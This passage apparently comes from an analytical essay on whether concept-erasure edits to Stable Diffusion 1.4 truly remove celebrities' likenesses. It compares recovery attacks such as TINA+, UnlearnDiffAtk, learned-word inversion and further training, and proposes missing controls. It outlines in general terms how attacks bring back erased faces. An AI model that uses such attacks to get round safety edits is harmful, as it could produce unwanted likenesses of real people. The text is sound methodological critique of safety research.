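After STEREO, inversion recovers Taylor Swift 94 percent of the time, and this rate can be divided by the rate for a complete stranger. If inversion recovered a stranger only 5 percent of the time, the ratio would be about 19, which would be strong evidence of memory. If it recovered a stranger 90 percent of the time, the ratio would be 1.04, which would be almost no evidence of memory.

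The random network doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth. It can't draw anyone, so a zero there shows only that TINA+ rejects one kind of false path. By contrast, a generator trained on millions of other faces but never on Swift's can turn noise into eyes, skin and hair, and the attack supplies a starting noise chosen to arrange them into her face.

The rate is probably high for strangers too. Xiang and colleagues note that inversion is an important tool for editing real photographs. Users edit pictures of themselves and their friends, so inversion has to work reasonably well on people the model doesn't know. Erasure also made little difference to the attack, since TINA+ recovered Swift in 100 percent of attempts on the unedited model and 96 percent on the model edited with ESD. Either the edit left her likeness in the model almost intact, or the attack hardly needed that likeness.

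A further complication is that the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the target pictures. The original network could certainly produce them, so an edited copy may reproduce them more easily than it would real photographs.

As further evidence, Xiang and colleagues report that the starting noises for four erased objects looked alike, but the networks' internal activations formed a separate cluster for each object. However, each object's noises went through a different network, the one from which ESD had erased that object. Four different networks could produce separate clusters even if none of them retained anything about its erased object.

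A learned word can also hold enough information to describe a face. Each token vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, while the face embeddings that Arc2Face uses to draw strangers have only 512. Arc2Face needed special training to read those embeddings, so this doesn't prove that an ordinary model could draw any stranger from one learned word. But textual inversion was designed to teach models new subjects, so the possibility is hard to dismiss. Strings of existing tokens hold much less information. Five tokens from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 amount to roughly 78 bits, which is enough to pick out a person the model can already draw but too little to describe an unfamiliar face in much detail. UnlearnDiffAtk uses existing tokens and TINA+ uses a learned word, so UnlearnDiffAtk's 98 percent after ESD is better evidence that the model retained the person than TINA+'s 96 percent.

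| Recovery test | What the attacker supplies | Comparison reported |
|---|---|---|
| Searched tokens | A short string, chosen with the help of a picture | Unedited model |
| Learned word vector | Hundreds of numbers fitted to pictures | Unedited model |
| Filling a gap | Part of a picture | Unedited model |
| Finishing a picture | An unfinished picture from the unedited model | Unedited model |
| TINA+ | A complete picture | Unedited model and random network |
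| Further training on others | Pictures of other people | Edited model before the training |

None of these studies reports the two most useful controls: a person absent from the model's training data, and a model trained without the target. These controls matter least when the attack is further training on other celebrities, because the attacker never supplies the erased face.

In another test that also supplied only the concept's name, Lu and colleagues added extra random noise after each denoising step, which lets generation move further from its usual path. The erased concept appeared in 30.7 percent of ESD-x's pictures and 21.9 percent of UCE's, but only 1.1 percent of STEREO's. These rates overstate how often the concept appears by chance, because the researchers generated several pictures at different noise levels and kept the one that best matched it. They also argue mathematically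 that extra noise gives an erased concept a probability above zero. This claim is true but weak, because such noise gives almost any picture some tiny probability, including one of a person absent from the training data.

The missing controls would be easy to run. Researchers could run TINA+ on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with photographs of Javier Milei, one of the politicians the model can't draw because they became prominent too late. If the attack reproduced him as reliably as it does Swift, it would be measuring the model's general ability to draw faces. The GIPHY detector dates from 2019 and may not recognize him, so researchers would need to compare face embeddings.

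Milei could also help with the other control, a model trained without the target. Researchers could add him through further training, as Verma and colleagues did, then erase him and attack the edited model. They could then run the same attack on the version from before he was added, which closely approximates a model that never saw him. Any difference in the success rate would measure what the erasure left in the model.

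TINA+ also sets a lower practical bar than the prompt searches. An attacker who already has a picture of someone and gets nearly the same picture back has gained very little. A new picture of the person in another place would be more harmful. It would also be more convincing evidence, because the supplied picture couldn't account for all of it.

### Do well-known faces come back more easily?

None of the recovery studies described here reports how many training pictures the erased people had. After erasure with STEREO, TINA+ recovered Swift twice as often as Musk. With 50 attempts each, that difference is too large to be chance, but it can't be attributed to the number of pictures because the comparison covers only two people, who differ in many other ways.

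Three people are too few to establish a trend, even if their image counts were known. Three recovery rates would match the order of three image counts by chance one time in six, and would match either that order or its reverse one time in three. With four people, a perfect match in either direction still happens by chance about 8 percent of the time. Getting below 5 percent takes at least five people in perfect order, and more if the order is imperfect.

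The order also changes with the erasure method. Musk had the highest rate after ESD, at 98 percent, and the lowest after STEREO, at 46 percent, although his image count was the same both times. The gaps after ESD amount to a single picture per person, which is too small to show a real ranking, but they also don't suggest a frequency effect that holds across methods. STEREO needed a separate edit for each person, and some edits may have worked better than others. The published results also don't include rates for Musk and Lambert on the unedited model, and those rates might already have been lower than Swift's.

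The experiment with 100 erased celebrities is much better suited to testing whether image frequency affects recovery. After MACE and further training, the detector recognised them 39.1 percent of the time on average. Suriyakumar and colleagues give only this average, which could hide large differences between people. Comparing each person's score with their image count in the data behind Stable Diffusion 1.4 would show whether the people with the most pictures came back first.

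MACE is the most suitable of the seven methods for this, because almost everyone returned after ESD and almost nobody did after UCE, which leaves little variation to explain. Researchers could also stop the further training at several points, starting with the 20 steps that brought back some of the ten erased celebrities, and record when each person first becomes recognisable. All 100 people are famous, so even this would not show what happens to someone with 300 pictures in the training data, whose likeness might be weak enough to disappear for good.
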